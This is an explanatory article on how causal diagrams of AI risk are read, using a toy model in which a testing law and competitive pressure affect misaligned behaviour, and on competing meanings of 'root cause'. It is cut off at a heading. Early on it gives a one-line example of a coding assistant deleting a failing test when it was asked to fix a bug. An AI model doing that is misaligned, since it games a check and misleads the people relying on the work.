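# Root causes and derived factors in causal diagrams of AI risk: tracing the effect of governance on misalignment

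## What causal diagrams of AI risk are and how they are read

A causal diagram connects factors with arrows, and each arrow means that changing the factor at its tail would change the factor at its head. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use these diagrams to work out how background conditions and policies might lead, through several steps, to outcomes such as AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the technique to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the biologist Sewall Wright, and names two later books as particularly influential, one by Judea Pearl and one by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. Statisticians and epidemiologists have since given the arrows a strict meaning. Writers on AI risk only sometimes use the arrows in this strict sense, so readers first need to check what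 the arrows in a given diagram mean.

### Misalignment and governance levers

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals or behaviour that its developers and users did not intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed is misaligned in a small way. A system that helps a criminal who asked for help is a different problem, usually called misuse. Even specialists use the term somewhat inconsistently. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) defines alignment in some parts of its diagram as getting a system to carry out its overseer's intentions dependably, and in others as getting it to try. These definitions differ because a clumsy system may try and fail, and a system with bad aims may behave well while someone is watching. A causal diagram needs an outcome that means one thing throughout, and a system's behaviour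 is easier to count than what it is trying to do.

A governance lever is a specific action that a government or other overseer can take or not take, such as passing a law that requires tests before release. "Better governance" is not a lever because it might mean several different actions, such as creating a larger inspectorate or a new liability rule. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main formal approaches to causation, explain that the effect of a treatment has a clear meaning only if the treatment does not come in several different versions. Their example of a badly defined treatment is obesity as a cause of heart disease. People reach a given body weight through diet, exercise or illness, and there is no reason to expect the same effect on the heart each time. A testing law is much closer to a single treatment, though one would still want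 to know which tests it requires, for which systems, and who checks the results.

### A small example

Suppose a country is considering such a law (L). If the law works as intended, developers put more effort into testing (T), fix a larger share of the faults in their systems (F), and deploy systems that show less misaligned behaviour (M). Competitive pressure (C) complicates this because it acts at three points.

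| Arrow | Effect | Why one might draw it |
|---|---|---|
| L → T | raises testing effort | Developers may not release a system until they have tested it |
| T → F | raises the share of faults fixed | Engineers can only fix faults that someone has found |
| F → M | lowers misaligned behaviour | Each repair removes an occasion for a system to misbehave |
| C → L | weakens the law | Firms that fear losing a race lobby for exemptions |
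| C → T | lowers testing effort | A rival can use the weeks spent on tests to release first |
| C → M | raises misaligned behaviour | Firms in a hurry give their systems riskier tasks and less supervision |

The example is invented, and every arrow in it is an assumption. Some of these assumptions resemble claims in the literature. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that a race between states or companies may create incentives to cut corners on safety, which roughly corresponds to the arrow from C to T. They present this as a plausible mechanism and do not measure it.

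### The parts of a diagram

A factor, which statisticians call a variable or a node, is anything that could have taken a different value. For example, the law might be in force or not, and testing effort might be high or low. An arrow from one factor to another stands for a direct effect, which means an effect that doesn't pass through any other factor in the diagram. The arrow from the law (L) to testing effort (T) leaves out intermediate factors such as compliance departments and budgets. If the diagram included them, the law's effect on testing would run through them, even though nothing in the world had changed.

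A path is a series of arrows joined end to end, whichever way they point. If they all point the same way, as in L → T → F → M, the first factor can influence the last through the factors in between, which are called mediators. Here T and F mediate the effect of the law on misaligned behaviour. In the path L ← C → M, C influences both L and M, but L does not influence M along this path. L and M will still tend to vary together because of C, even if the law has no effect. A common cause like C is called a confounder.

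Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is also a claim. The example has no arrow from L to M, which means that the law affects behaviour only through testing. If so, then among countries with the same competitive pressure and testing effort, knowing which ones have the law should not help predict how AI systems behave there. This would be wrong if, for example, the law frightened a few developers into withdrawing their riskiest products without testing anything, and the diagram would then need an arrow from L to M. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow allows for a direct effect of any size, however small, while omitting it rules out any direct effect.

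The example is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Directed" means that every connection has a direction, and "acyclic" means that following the arrows forward never leads back to the starting point. The second condition limits how well the graph can represent policy, since a run of bad incidents may well prompt a legislature to act, and showing that would require an arrow from M back to L.

A DAG records which factors depend on which, and nothing about how. The words "raises" and "lowers" in the table are already an addition to it. A structural causal model supplies what is missing. In the formal definition, which *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* repeats from Pearl, such a model has four ingredients: external variables U, whose causes lie outside the model; internal variables V; a set of equations F that gives each internal variable its value; and a probability distribution over U. For the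 example the equations are:

C = f_C(U_C)
L = f_L(C, U_L)
T = f_T(L, C, U_T)
F = f_F(T, U_F)
M = f_M(F, C, U_M)

Each factor is a function of the factors with arrows into it, plus a U term for everything the diagram leaves out. (The F on the left of the fourth line is the share of faults fixed, not the set of equations, which is also usually written F.) The functions can take any form. For example, the law might raise testing a lot where competition is fierce and very little where it is mild, because developers with time to spare were testing anyway. The third equation can express this, but the two arrows into T can't, so a reader can't tell from the diagram alone whether the law's effect depends on competition.

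### Seeing and doing

Someone who wants to know whether the law works might compare how often deployed systems misbehave in countries with and without it. This comparison gives P(M | L), the probability of misaligned behaviour given that the law is observed to be in force. A minister deciding whether to introduce the law needs a different quantity, the probability of misaligned behaviour if the law is imposed, which Pearl writes as P(M | do(L)). *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, an ecological study with the same problem, describes this as the distinction between "observing" and "doing", and points out that doing takes more knowledge. Finding a correlation requires only enough observations, but predicting the effect of an intervention requires either an experiment or a model of the causal paths, including common causes.

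In the example, the two quantities differ because of C. Countries with mild competition pass the law more easily, and their developers would test more and deploy more cautiously even without it. Simply comparing countries with and without the law therefore overstates the law's effect, because the difference also includes the effect of milder competition.

An intervention sets a factor to a value from outside. In the diagram, this deletes the arrows that point into the factor and leaves everything else unchanged. *Causality, mediation and time* reports that Pearl calls this operation surgery. Setting L deletes only the arrow from C to L. In the equations, a fixed value replaces the line for L, and the other four lines stay the same. Competition no longer affects which countries have the law, but it still reduces testing and still worsens behaviour directly.

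The difference is easy to see once both quantities are written out, with l for a state of the law and c for a level of competition:

P(M | L = l) = Σ_c P(M | L = l, C = c) · P(C = c | L = l)

P(M | do(L = l)) = Σ_c P(M | L = l, C = c) · P(C = c)

Both lines average the probability of misaligned behaviour over the levels of competition, and they differ only in the weights. The upper line weights each level by how common it is among countries whose law is in state l, and the lower line by how common it is among all countries. If C had no influence on L, the weights would match, and observing the law in state l would give the same probability of misaligned behaviour as setting it to l. This is why randomised experiments work. A coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so nothing else has an arrow into it.

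In principle, analysts can use the lower formula to learn about an intervention without carrying it out. To do so, they must have measured C, each level of competition must include some countries with the law and some without, and there must be no other unmeasured common cause. Public anxiety about AI could easily be one, if it makes legislators more likely to pass the law and developers more cautious. Holding every available factor constant can also hide the law's effect. An analyst who compared only countries with equal testing effort would remove the route by which the law is supposed to work, and on this diagram, with C also held constant, would find that the law has no effect.

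The surgery also relies on the assumption that replacing the mechanism behind one factor leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Wang and colleagues call this autonomy when it is applied to equations and modularity when it is applied to graphs. The assumption is often reasonable for a drug in a trial, but less obviously so for a law. Companies may comply very differently with a testing rule forced through against the whole industry than with one the industry helped to write, and the equation for T would then depend on how the law was passed. In that case, P(M | do(L)) would not be a single well-defined quantity unless one specified how the law was passed.

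Another way to express the causal question is to give each country two possible outcomes: the rate of misaligned behaviour it would have with the law and the rate it would have without it. We can observe at most one of them at any moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually address it by estimating an average effect over many cases rather than the effect in each one. This works better for patients than for countries, because there are far fewer countries to average over.

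"What would the law do?" is also a different question from "would the law have prevented last year's incident?" Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is worth the same as calling tails, so the effect of the choice is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000. Backward-looking questions like this, called counterfactual questions, usually need stronger assumptions, often ones that nobody can test. Public argument about regulation tends to start with these harder questions because it tends to start from a particular disaster.

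### Earlier maps of AI risk

Most of the well-known maps of AI risk do not meet this standard, and some of their makers said so clearly.

Cottier and Shah drew their diagram to help researchers find where they disagree. The boxes contain disputed hypotheses phrased as questions, such as whether the first AI system to match people at nearly all economically relevant tasks will act like a single goal-directed agent, or whether present machine-learning methods can reach that level. A reader answers yes or no, or defers, and follows the arrows to the arguments and research programmes that the answer supports. The arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", meaning that believing one thing gives some reason to believe another.

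An exchange in the comments shows how much the map differs from a causal diagram. A reader asked why one arrow was there and suggested that it should point elsewhere. One of the map's makers replied that, after some months, they were no longer certain of the original reason, and that the proposed connection was too weak to fit within the diagram's "clutter budget". Omitting weak connections is sensible in a drawing meant to guide discussion, but it would be a mistake in a DAG, where an absent arrow means no direct effect. Another comment observed that the map covered technical hypotheses and omitted social ones, such as whether AI researchers will be careful by default. The law in the example has to act on testing effort, which is a social factor of the kind the map omits.

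*Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe* (Aird, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2020) focuses on the causes of existential catastrophe, which it defines as the extinction of humanity or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. In its basic path for a dangerous technology, someone develops hazardous information, the information spreads, someone uses it, a harmful event follows, civilisation collapses, and the collapse leads to existential catastrophe. Other routes skip steps. Military scientists might release a pathogen they developed themselves, without the information spreading, and a laboratory accident requires neither spread nor deliberate use. Green arrows run from types of intervention to the steps they target, and an intervention may make a step less likely or less dangerous.

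The shortcuts are the most useful part for anyone thinking about policy, because an intervention on a step protects only against the paths that pass through that step. Restrictions on publishing, for instance, do nothing about an accident in the laboratory where the work began. The arrow from C to M in the example is a similar shortcut, which stays open however well the testing law works. The post, written for Convergence Analysis, says the diagrams were not designed to capture quantitative estimates or feedback loops, among other things, but suggests they could be a starting point for a numerical model.

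*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022) extends Cottier and Shah's map, using a literature review and conversations with experts. Its model begins with analogies and general prior beliefs about AI. It then covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of progress after that, the chance that training produces systems with optimising processes of their own, and the effect that different kinds of safety research might have. It ends with ways in which people could lose control. The software version accepts probability estimates, so a user can change a belief near the start and see how the outcomes change.

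An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one node changes the probability estimate for another, whether or not the first affects the second. MTAIR is therefore mostly not a causal model, though it looks much like one. For example, a falling barometer raises the estimated probability of a storm but does not cause the storm. This distinction hardly matters for estimating how large a risk is, but it matters a great deal for choosing a policy, because changing something that only indicates a risk does not reduce the risk. Later projects also took a quantitative approach. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step argument about power-seeking AI into a software model with explicit probability distributions.

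The graph by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen comes closest to the diagrams that concern policymakers. Present and near-term AI is on the left. Arrows lead from it to its effects on cybersecurity, on the information people receive, and on relations between states, companies and citizens. Further arrows lead from those effects to recognised sources of existential risk such as nuclear war, pandemics and misaligned AI. The colour of an arrow shows the type of mechanism: cyan for an AI arms race, orange for war between great powers, and magenta for corporate lobbying and government regulation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen aimed to show that some causal routes from AI to catastrophe do not depend on a hypothetical future system.

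They also tried to infer priorities from the diagram, after warning that such deductions are "speculative at best" because they depend on how large each effect is and how much each source adds to the total risk. In their discussion, relations between states affect five of the six sources of risk, while relations between a state and its citizens affect only one. They therefore judged relations between states particularly important for research, though they called this conclusion highly uncertain. The warning seems right and, if anything, too mild, because the number of arrows leaving a factor depends partly on how finely the diagram divides the things they point to. If it split pandemics into natural and engineered ones, a factor that affects both would gain an arrow without becoming any more dangerous.

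### QURI's AI Transition Model

The Longterm Wiki of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) includes an AI Transition Model that sorts the factors of a diagram into four layers: root causes, derived factors, direct factors and finally the target, which is the outcome the diagram is meant to explain. The layers show at a glance how far each factor is from the outcome, which the earlier maps do not. The wiki's drawing rules forbid loops, and its arrows are labeled strong, medium or weak.

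The small example fits the scheme fairly well. M is the target, F is a direct factor, and T is derived. The law is also derived, because competitive pressure has an arrow into it, although a minister would probably see the law as the starting point. Competitive pressure is the only factor with no arrow into it, so it belongs in the root layer. But it also has an arrow straight to M, which makes it a direct factor too. A layout that gives each factor only one place can't show it in both layers.

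Several other kinds of diagram look similar to causal diagrams but are read differently. In an argument map, an arrow runs from a reason to the claim it supports. An influence diagram adds decisions and the decision-maker's goals to the uncertain factors, and an arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards, through "and" and "or" gates, to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. The tree in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* is a classification, so its lines join categories of existential risk to their subcategories and do not represent causation.

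QURI studied what to call its own diagrams and found the name "cause-effect" misleading. The name can lead readers to take each arrow as a claim about what would happen if someone intervened, but a diagram can have neat layers and sensible labels even if nobody has checked any of these claims.

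## When a factor counts as a root cause

The word "root" can mislead in the same way as "cause-effect". A root factor is a factor with no arrow pointing into it in a given diagram, while a root cause is supposed to be the deepest explanation of an outcome, which is a claim about the world. Readers can easily mistake a root factor for a root cause because a factor at the top of a page, with everything else connected below it, looks like an origin.

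### Where the drawing stops

A factor is a root in the first sense if the diagram shows no causes for it, even if it has causes that the diagram leaves out. For example, "Misalignment Potential" is one of the seven root factors in QURI's model, but it is the target in the wiki's governance diagram. Both can be right, because QURI's model traces the effects of misalignment and the governance diagram traces its causes.

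Ozzie Gooen of QURI shared an early, high-level causal diagram of AI risk that began with a set of "root factors". He called it a draft and said that Claude, a language model, had generated most of the lines. One reader objected that it seemed wrong to make governance a subcomponent, since it could arguably control everything at the top level. Gooen replied that he had meant the diagram to be broad and elegant, not to flag the most important nodes, and that many critical things were "just subcomponents". That is a reasonable way to draw a diagram, but the reader took position as a sign of importance, and other readers probably will too.

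Competitive pressure (C) in the small example is also a root factor because no row in the table of arrows ends in C. If someone adds a factor for the profits that firms expect from being first to market, with an arrow into C, competitive pressure becomes a derived factor, but its effect on testing and on misaligned behaviour stays the same. Any root factor can lose its status this way. Where people stop tracing causes also depends on what they hope to change. Some writers on alignment look for root causes only inside the AI system, for instance in how it represents its goals, and treat governance failures as amplifying the problem.

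### Exogenous, earliest or necessary

A statistician might define a root as an exogenous variable, meaning one whose causes lie outside the model. Taken literally, this definition doesn't single out competitive pressure (C), because each of the example's five factors has a separate exogenous variable behind it. Competitive pressure has U_C, and the law (L) has U_L, which covers such things as a minister's personal conviction. The example therefore has five roots under this definition, and the law is as much a starting point as competition is.

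A more useful version adds that U_C is independent of the other U terms, so that no hidden factor moves both competition and something else in the diagram. It then follows that

P(M | C = c) = P(M | do(C = c))

An analyst can then learn the effect of competition by observing its level, without having to set it, which is not true of the law. But this works only if the diagram is right to show no arrows into competition, and it may not be. A leap in what AI systems can do could attract new competitors and also make the systems harder to supervise. A simple comparison of countries with fierce and mild competition would then be misleading.

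A factor can come earlier in time without being upstream in the diagram, so "root" cannot simply mean first in time. Suppose a country passed its testing law and a price war broke out among developers two years later. The law came first, though the diagram has an arrow from competition (C) to the law (L). (Competition at the time of the vote and competition during the price war are strictly two factors, which matters once policy responds to events.) Ross and Kendler's *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine* discusses a cleaner example, in which genes and processed meat both affect the risk of stomach cancer and neither works through the other. People have their genes long before they choose their diet, but the genes are not upstream of the diet.

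A third candidate criterion is necessity, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without the factor. Neither competition nor the lack of a law is necessary for misaligned behaviour in general, because a developer with no rivals, under a strict law, could still train a system that pursues the wrong goal. Either may be necessary in a particular incident. Suppose a developer skipped a safety test that would have caught the fault. If it did so to beat a rival and would have ignored a law requiring the test, competition was necessary but the lack of a law was not. If it did so to save money and would have obeyed such a law, only the lack of a law was necessary. Sometimes both are necessary, but so are electricity and the invention of the computer, so necessity gives no reason to single out one of them as the root cause.

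### The "five whys" and the best place to intervene

Accident investigators have argued for years about another assumption, that the deepest cause is the best place to act. The simplest method that relies on it is the "five whys", from Toyota's production system. An investigator asks why a problem occurred, then asks why that cause occurred, and so on, usually five times. The investigator treats the last answer as the root cause and aims the remedy at it.

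*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) retells the favourite teaching example, much of which is false. In the example, the Washington Monument was deteriorating because staff used harsh chemicals to clean off pigeon droppings. The pigeons came for the spiders, the spiders for the midges, and the midges for the lights, which came on there before anywhere else. The remedy was to switch the lights on an hour later. In fact, the building was the Lincoln Memorial, water caused the damage, and pigeons had nothing to do with it. The midges and the lights were real, and the delay reduced the midges by about 85 percent, but the lights went back on after tourists complained that they couldn't take their photographs.

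The consultant had found a real cause far up the chain and correctly predicted the effect of changing it, but it was still the wrong thing to change. Competitive pressure could turn out the same way. A government might reduce it by letting the leading developers merge, but would then have to defend higher prices and a firm that nobody can challenge.

Card's main example is a hospital patient who receives another patient's medication. One team might trace this from an unchecked wristband through a missing wristband, a broken printer and a label jam to poor product design. Another might start from two patients with similar names in one room and continue through a nursing shortage and a norovirus outbreak to a culture of "just get the job done". A fuller tree for the same incident contains 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, of which the five whys would pick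 out one or two. The choice of chain also affects whether the printer's manufacturer or the hospital's managers have to act.

The same split arises easily in the small example. Suppose two teams ask why a deployed system misbehaved. Both answer that it had a fault, that nobody had found the fault, and that the developer had cut its tests. When they ask why the developer cut the tests, one team answers that no law required them, and the other that a rival was about to release. Neither team has made a mistake, but the first recommends a law and the second blames the race.

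Card also disputes the assumption directly, arguing that if a hospital could put one perfect safeguard anywhere in the tree, it should put it near the harm, because a device that made it impossible to give a drug without checking the wristband would make the printer irrelevant. This is right if every path to the harm runs through that last step, but in the small example the shortcut from C to M would bypass even a perfect safeguard at F. Perfect safeguards are also rare, and Card allows that a distant cause such as workplace culture may be worth changing because it affects almost every other safety problem.

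Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, extend the criticism of the five whys to the whole family of methods that hospitals use after serious incidents. They object to the name, which implies that there is one root cause, or a few. They also argue that because investigators work to a deadline inside the organisation where the incident happened, they may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" that leaves out whatever the organisation can't or won't fix. In one case, a surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye. Investigators blamed a failed double check and having two lenses in the room, and the hospital responded with training, a poster and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later a different surgeon chose the wrong lens. One repeat doesn't prove that the analysis was bad, but the incentive to settle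 on a convenient cause would also apply to AI, where a developer investigating its own incident has reason to find a gap in its tests and a regulator has reason to find a gap in the law.

Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer, does not look for a root cause. She treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts using her method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), consider everyone who was supposed to keep the system safe, from operators to regulators, and ask why their actions made sense to them at the time. Card recommends CAST among the alternatives to the five whys, and Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) brought a critique partly inspired by Leveson to software operations. In the small example, such an analysis would cover legislators, inspectors, managers and engineers. It would include both competition and the missing law without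 treating either as the cause.

Root cause analysis has kept some support despite its critics. Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016) accepts most of the pitfalls that Peerally and colleagues list but still calls it probably the most important learning tool that an organisation with a good safety culture has. However, *Root Cause Analysis* notes that few data support the practice's effectiveness, and also records a proposal to rename it "systems analysis". The five whys has lost more support. Card counted England's National Health Service among the technique's promoters, but NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) describes it as a way to conduct a "very superficial review" and rules it out as a key technique for investigating incidents in complex systems.

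In another method, the interrelationship digraph, a team writes down possible causes, joins them with arrows, and takes the factor with the most outgoing arrows as the root cause. Here that is competitive pressure, which has three, while the law, testing and repairs have one each. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Tools and Training* lists as an advantage that a team can find root causes this way "even when credible data does not exist". The method is fine for bringing a team's assumptions into the open, but its result is worth no more as a finding about the world than the priorities that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen read off their arrows, and for the same reason.

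### Fundamental causes and the quarrel over "distal"

Epidemiologists have a similar dispute. In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, Link and Phelan (1995) criticized their field for concentrating on factors close to disease, such as diet and cholesterol, and neglecting what "puts people at risk of risks". They proposed the term "fundamental cause" for a social condition that gives people access to resources that help them avoid disease, affects many diseases through many mechanisms, and stays associated with disease even when those mechanisms change.

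Their main candidate is socioeconomic status. The International Classification of Diseases sorts causes of death into 14 main groups, and low status goes with higher mortality in every one of them. This association has persisted despite radical changes in the diseases and risk factors that were supposed to explain it, according to *Social conditions as fundamental causes of health inequalities* (2010), a later account of the theory. The proposed reason is that money, knowledge, prestige, power and useful connections help people deal with whatever the current danger is. *Research in Profiles* (2003) summarised the theory for policymakers by calling social conditions "the root causes of health inequalities".

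This meaning of "root" is useful because it leads to a prediction. If policy closes one route from the cause to the outcome, the association between them will return by another. Competitive pressure might behave like this, since firms that have to test may look for the quickest tests that satisfy an inspector, or make up the lost time by supervising their systems less. The small example only partly captures the idea, because its three arrows out of C are fixed and closing one doesn't affect the other two. A fundamental cause would open new routes or strengthen existing ones, and the diagram would need more arrows to show that. The analogy is also loose, because competitive pressure is not a resource that protects whoever has more of it. The prediction would need testing in AI development before anyone relied on it. The testing law doesn't meet the definition, since it has only one route to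 the outcome in the example.

In 2008, the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger argued for dropping the terms "proximal" and "distal" cause and speaking instead of levels, pathways and power. As Ross and Kendler report her argument, the two words first described position in the body. They then acquired a sense of time, and physics added the suggestion that nearer causes are stronger, as with forces that weaken over distance. A "distal" cause may therefore be remote, early or weak, and a cause that is one of these need not be the others. For example, a decision in Washington can be the main reason people at the other end of the country have access to health care. The Harvard Global Health Institute's *Drivers of Health* adds that income and place of residence can't be sorted into upstream and downstream causes, because they influence each other.

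Ross and Kendler accept much of this but would keep the words, as long as they refer only to causal order. They show that social factors can take any position in that order. Poor access to clean water is upstream of infection, and diet acts in parallel with genes. In studies of schooling, parents' genes influence the home they create, which influences how far the child gets in education, so the social factor is nearer the outcome. They also don't think that policy generally works better at either end of the chain. Restrictions on the marketing and availability of alcohol reduce alcoholism more than individual treatment, while in the schooling case the home may be easier to change than anything upstream of it.

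According to Ross and Kendler, the choice of cause depends on what one wants to explain. The reason AI systems misbehave more in one country than in another can differ from the reason a particular system misbehaved. If competition were equally fierce everywhere, it would explain none of the difference between countries, even if it doubled the rate of misaligned behaviour in all of them.

### Woodward's criteria

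The philosopher James Woodward compares causes without regard to how far upstream they are. He holds that causes that all pass the test of intervention may still differ in ways that matter. *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* contrasts such criteria for distinguishing among causes with the view, which it links to John Stuart Mill, that all the causes of an outcome are on a par.

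A causal relation is stable to the extent that it holds when background conditions change. The arrow from competition to less testing looks rather unstable, because rivals may compete on reliability and test more if customers can tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. The law's effect on testing also depends on a background condition, an inspectorate that developers take seriously, but a government has some control over that.

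Specificity is how finely one can control the effect through the cause. Woodward compares a radio's tuning dial, which selects among many stations, with its on-off switch. A law can be somewhat like the dial, because legislators can choose which systems need which tests. Competitive pressure resembles the switch, and changing it affects prices, wages and release dates together.

A description of a cause is proportional if it contains enough detail and no more. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red will peck at a scarlet card, but "the card was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card too. "Competitive pressure" may be too broad, because it includes price competition. If only competition over release dates leads firms to cut tests, the diagram should show that as the factor.

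The law is clearly ahead on specificity and perhaps on stability, although it is not a root factor in the diagram. The third criterion is more contentious. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's account puts too few limits on the choice of variables, so that it either fails to favour broader explanations or favours ones so broad that they are almost empty. The second problem can arise in diagrams of AI risk, where a box labeled "governance" can be too broad to explain much.

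### Calculating a root cause

Computer scientists have tried to define "root cause" formally, mainly to help engineers find out why a cloud service slowed down or a sensor reading jumped. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, begin by observing that the standard formalisms offer no obvious way to make sense of a root cause. A causal model gives the probability that a factor takes an extreme value, given its direct causes, but that probability alone doesn't explain why the value occurred.

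Janzing and colleagues ask how unusual each value is given the values of its direct causes, because the most extreme value isn't always the root cause. In their example, Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose X is 2 and N is 1, so Y is 3. Y has a standard deviation of √2, so it is about 2.1 standard deviations from its mean, slightly further out than X. But Y's value is not surprising given X, and X explains most of it.

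Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, turn this into a division of responsibility. For an unusually high rate of misaligned behaviour m, and with "at least m" as the measure of extremeness, the score to divide is

S(m) = −log P(M ≥ m)

so a rarer event has a higher score. The method then asks, for each factor j, whether the event would still have been so extreme if that factor's own mechanism had behaved normally. To simulate normal behaviour, it replaces the factor's U term with a random draw from its usual distribution. If I is the set of factors already treated this way, the contribution of factor j is

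C(j | I) = log [ P_I(M ≥ m) / P_{I+j}(M ≥ m) ]

where P_I is the probability after redrawing the U terms in I and P_{I+j} is the probability after redrawing that of j as well. (The C here is a contribution, not competitive pressure.) The result can depend on the order in which one takes the factors, so the method averages over all orders. These averages are Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and they add up to S(m).

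Suppose a serious incident occurs only when competition is fierce and a developer's testing breaks down. Competition is fierce half the time, and testing breaks down one time in a hundred, independently of competition. The incident then has probability 1/200 and a score of log 200, or about 5.3. Competition contributes log 2, about 0.7, and the breakdown contributes log 100, about 4.6. The breakdown therefore gets 87 percent of the responsibility, although the incident needed both. If competition were always fierce, it would contribute log 1, which is zero. Budhathoki and colleagues state the general principle that only other rare events can explain a rare event. A permanent background condition, which is what most people mean by a root cause of AI risk, can never be a root cause in this sense.

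How much the method attributes to the absence of a law also depends on the country. It attributes very little to the absence in a country where competition is fierce and such laws almost never pass, because the absence is expected there. The absence can be a large contributor if competition is mild and the law would normally have passed, but a vote failed by accident.

Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random causal graphs, where it ranked the planted root causes better than a baseline that looked for extreme values. It did no worse than the baseline even after they removed 40 percent of the arrows, though they warn against generalising from this. They also applied it to four days of extreme flow at a river station in England in March 2019. It attributed the extreme flow mainly to high flows in the three rivers upstream, which is sensible but unsurprising. Both tests depended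 on things that AI policy lacks. The river study, for example, had 3,267 daily measurements and an undisputed equation, because water that passes the upper stations arrives at the lower one.

Later work loosens some of the requirements. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (2024) avoids the calculation over all orders, which grows very quickly with the number of factors, and includes a method that doesn't need the causal graph. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) allows the root cause to be either an unusual factor or a changed connection between factors. The second extension fits regulation well. If an inspectorate loses half its staff, the law is still in force and competition hasn't changed, but the arrow from L to T is weaker.

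### Which factor each meaning picks

| Meaning of "root" | Competitive pressure (C) | Testing law (L) |
|---|---|---|
| No arrow into it in the drawing | Yes | No |
| Has an external source of variation | Yes, U_C | Yes, U_L |
| Observing it is as good as setting it | Yes, if it shares no hidden cause with M | No |
| Earliest in time | Depends on the dates | Depends on the dates |
| Necessary for a given incident | If the incident would not have happened without rivals | If the law would have prevented it |
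| Most outgoing arrows | Yes, three | No, one |
| Finds new routes when old ones close | Possibly | No |
| A government can set it directly | No | Yes |
| Unusual, given its own causes | Only where competition is unusually fierce | Only where one would have expected the law to pass |

A campaigner who calls competition the root cause of misalignment and a minister who starts from the law may agree on every arrow in the diagram. The campaigner may choose competition because it affects many other factors, and the minister may choose the law because a parliament can vote on it. Which factor to change is a separate question, because being able to set a factor doesn't mean that setting it will have much effect.

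There is still a good case for keeping the term "root cause", because without it people tend to focus on the causes closest to the harm. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports four studies in which one person instructs another to do something that kills someone. Participants rated the person who carried out the act as more of a cause than the person who gave the instruction, although the death required both. Researchers can also shift their attention to nearer causes. Link and Phelan cite a count of publications from 1966 to 1985 in which work on social class and mental disorder fell sharply while work on stress, a step closer to the illness, grew quickly. Even Card, who wants investigators to abandon the five whys, would keep the method in the classroom, because tracing the stain on the marble back to the midges and then the lights teaches students to look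 beyond the immediate problem. After an engineer patches a faulty AI system, someone still needs to ask why the tests missed the fault, and using the term "root cause" encourages people to ask that question.

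## Derived factors, direct factors and aggregates

Every factor below the root layer depends on something above it, and that dependence can be causal or arithmetic. Epidemiologists call a variable "derived" when it is calculated from other variables, as with body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. In QURI's scheme, a derived factor is one that depends on others further up the diagram. Testing effort (T) in the small example is derived only in QURI's sense, because the law affects it by changing what developers do. The arrows look the same for both kinds of dependence, and a reader who mistakes arithmetic for causation can get the size or even the sign of an effect wrong.

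### Causes, parts and calculations

An arrow from A to B might mean that A causes B, that A is part of B, or that someone calculates B from A. To distinguish these meanings, it helps to ask whether A could change while B stayed fixed, and whether a change in A takes time to reach B.

| Meaning of the arrow | Example | Could A change while B stays fixed? | Does the change take time? |
|---|---|---|---|
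| A causes B | A testing law (A) raises testing effort (B) | Yes, if someone sets B from outside | Yes |
| A is part of B | Hours of outside testing (A) count towards total testing hours (B) | Only if another part shrinks by the same amount | No |
| Someone calculates B from A | Incidents (A) divided by deployments give the incident rate (B) | Only if another input offsets the change | No |

*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between components and their total as definitional, so no experiment can break it. If outside testing rises by 100 hours and in-house testing stays the same, total testing must rise by 100 hours. A regulator could, in principle, break the link between the law and testing hours by fixing every developer's hours, which would then stay the same even if the law were repealed.

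These questions separate causes from the other two relations, but to tell parts from calculations, one has to look at how B is built. Parts share the unit of the whole and add up to it, and one can often measure the whole on its own. A calculated factor may involve division or subtraction, may combine inputs from different years, and often has no value until someone has measured the inputs.

*Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)* (Berrie, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) proposes a notation that would prevent much of the confusion. It uses double lines for arrows into a factor that other factors fully determine, and dashed lines for arrows out of it, as a reminder that the factor has no effect beyond the effects of whatever determines it. For instance, BMI adds no information once weight and height are in the diagram.

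Rates need particular care. Berrie and colleagues recount that Karl Pearson warned in 1897 that two ratios with the same denominator will tend to correlate even if their numerators are unrelated. Suppose an analyst compares countries' testing hours per deployment with their incidents per deployment. Countries with few deployments will tend to score high on both, so testing will look harmful.

### An inherited sign

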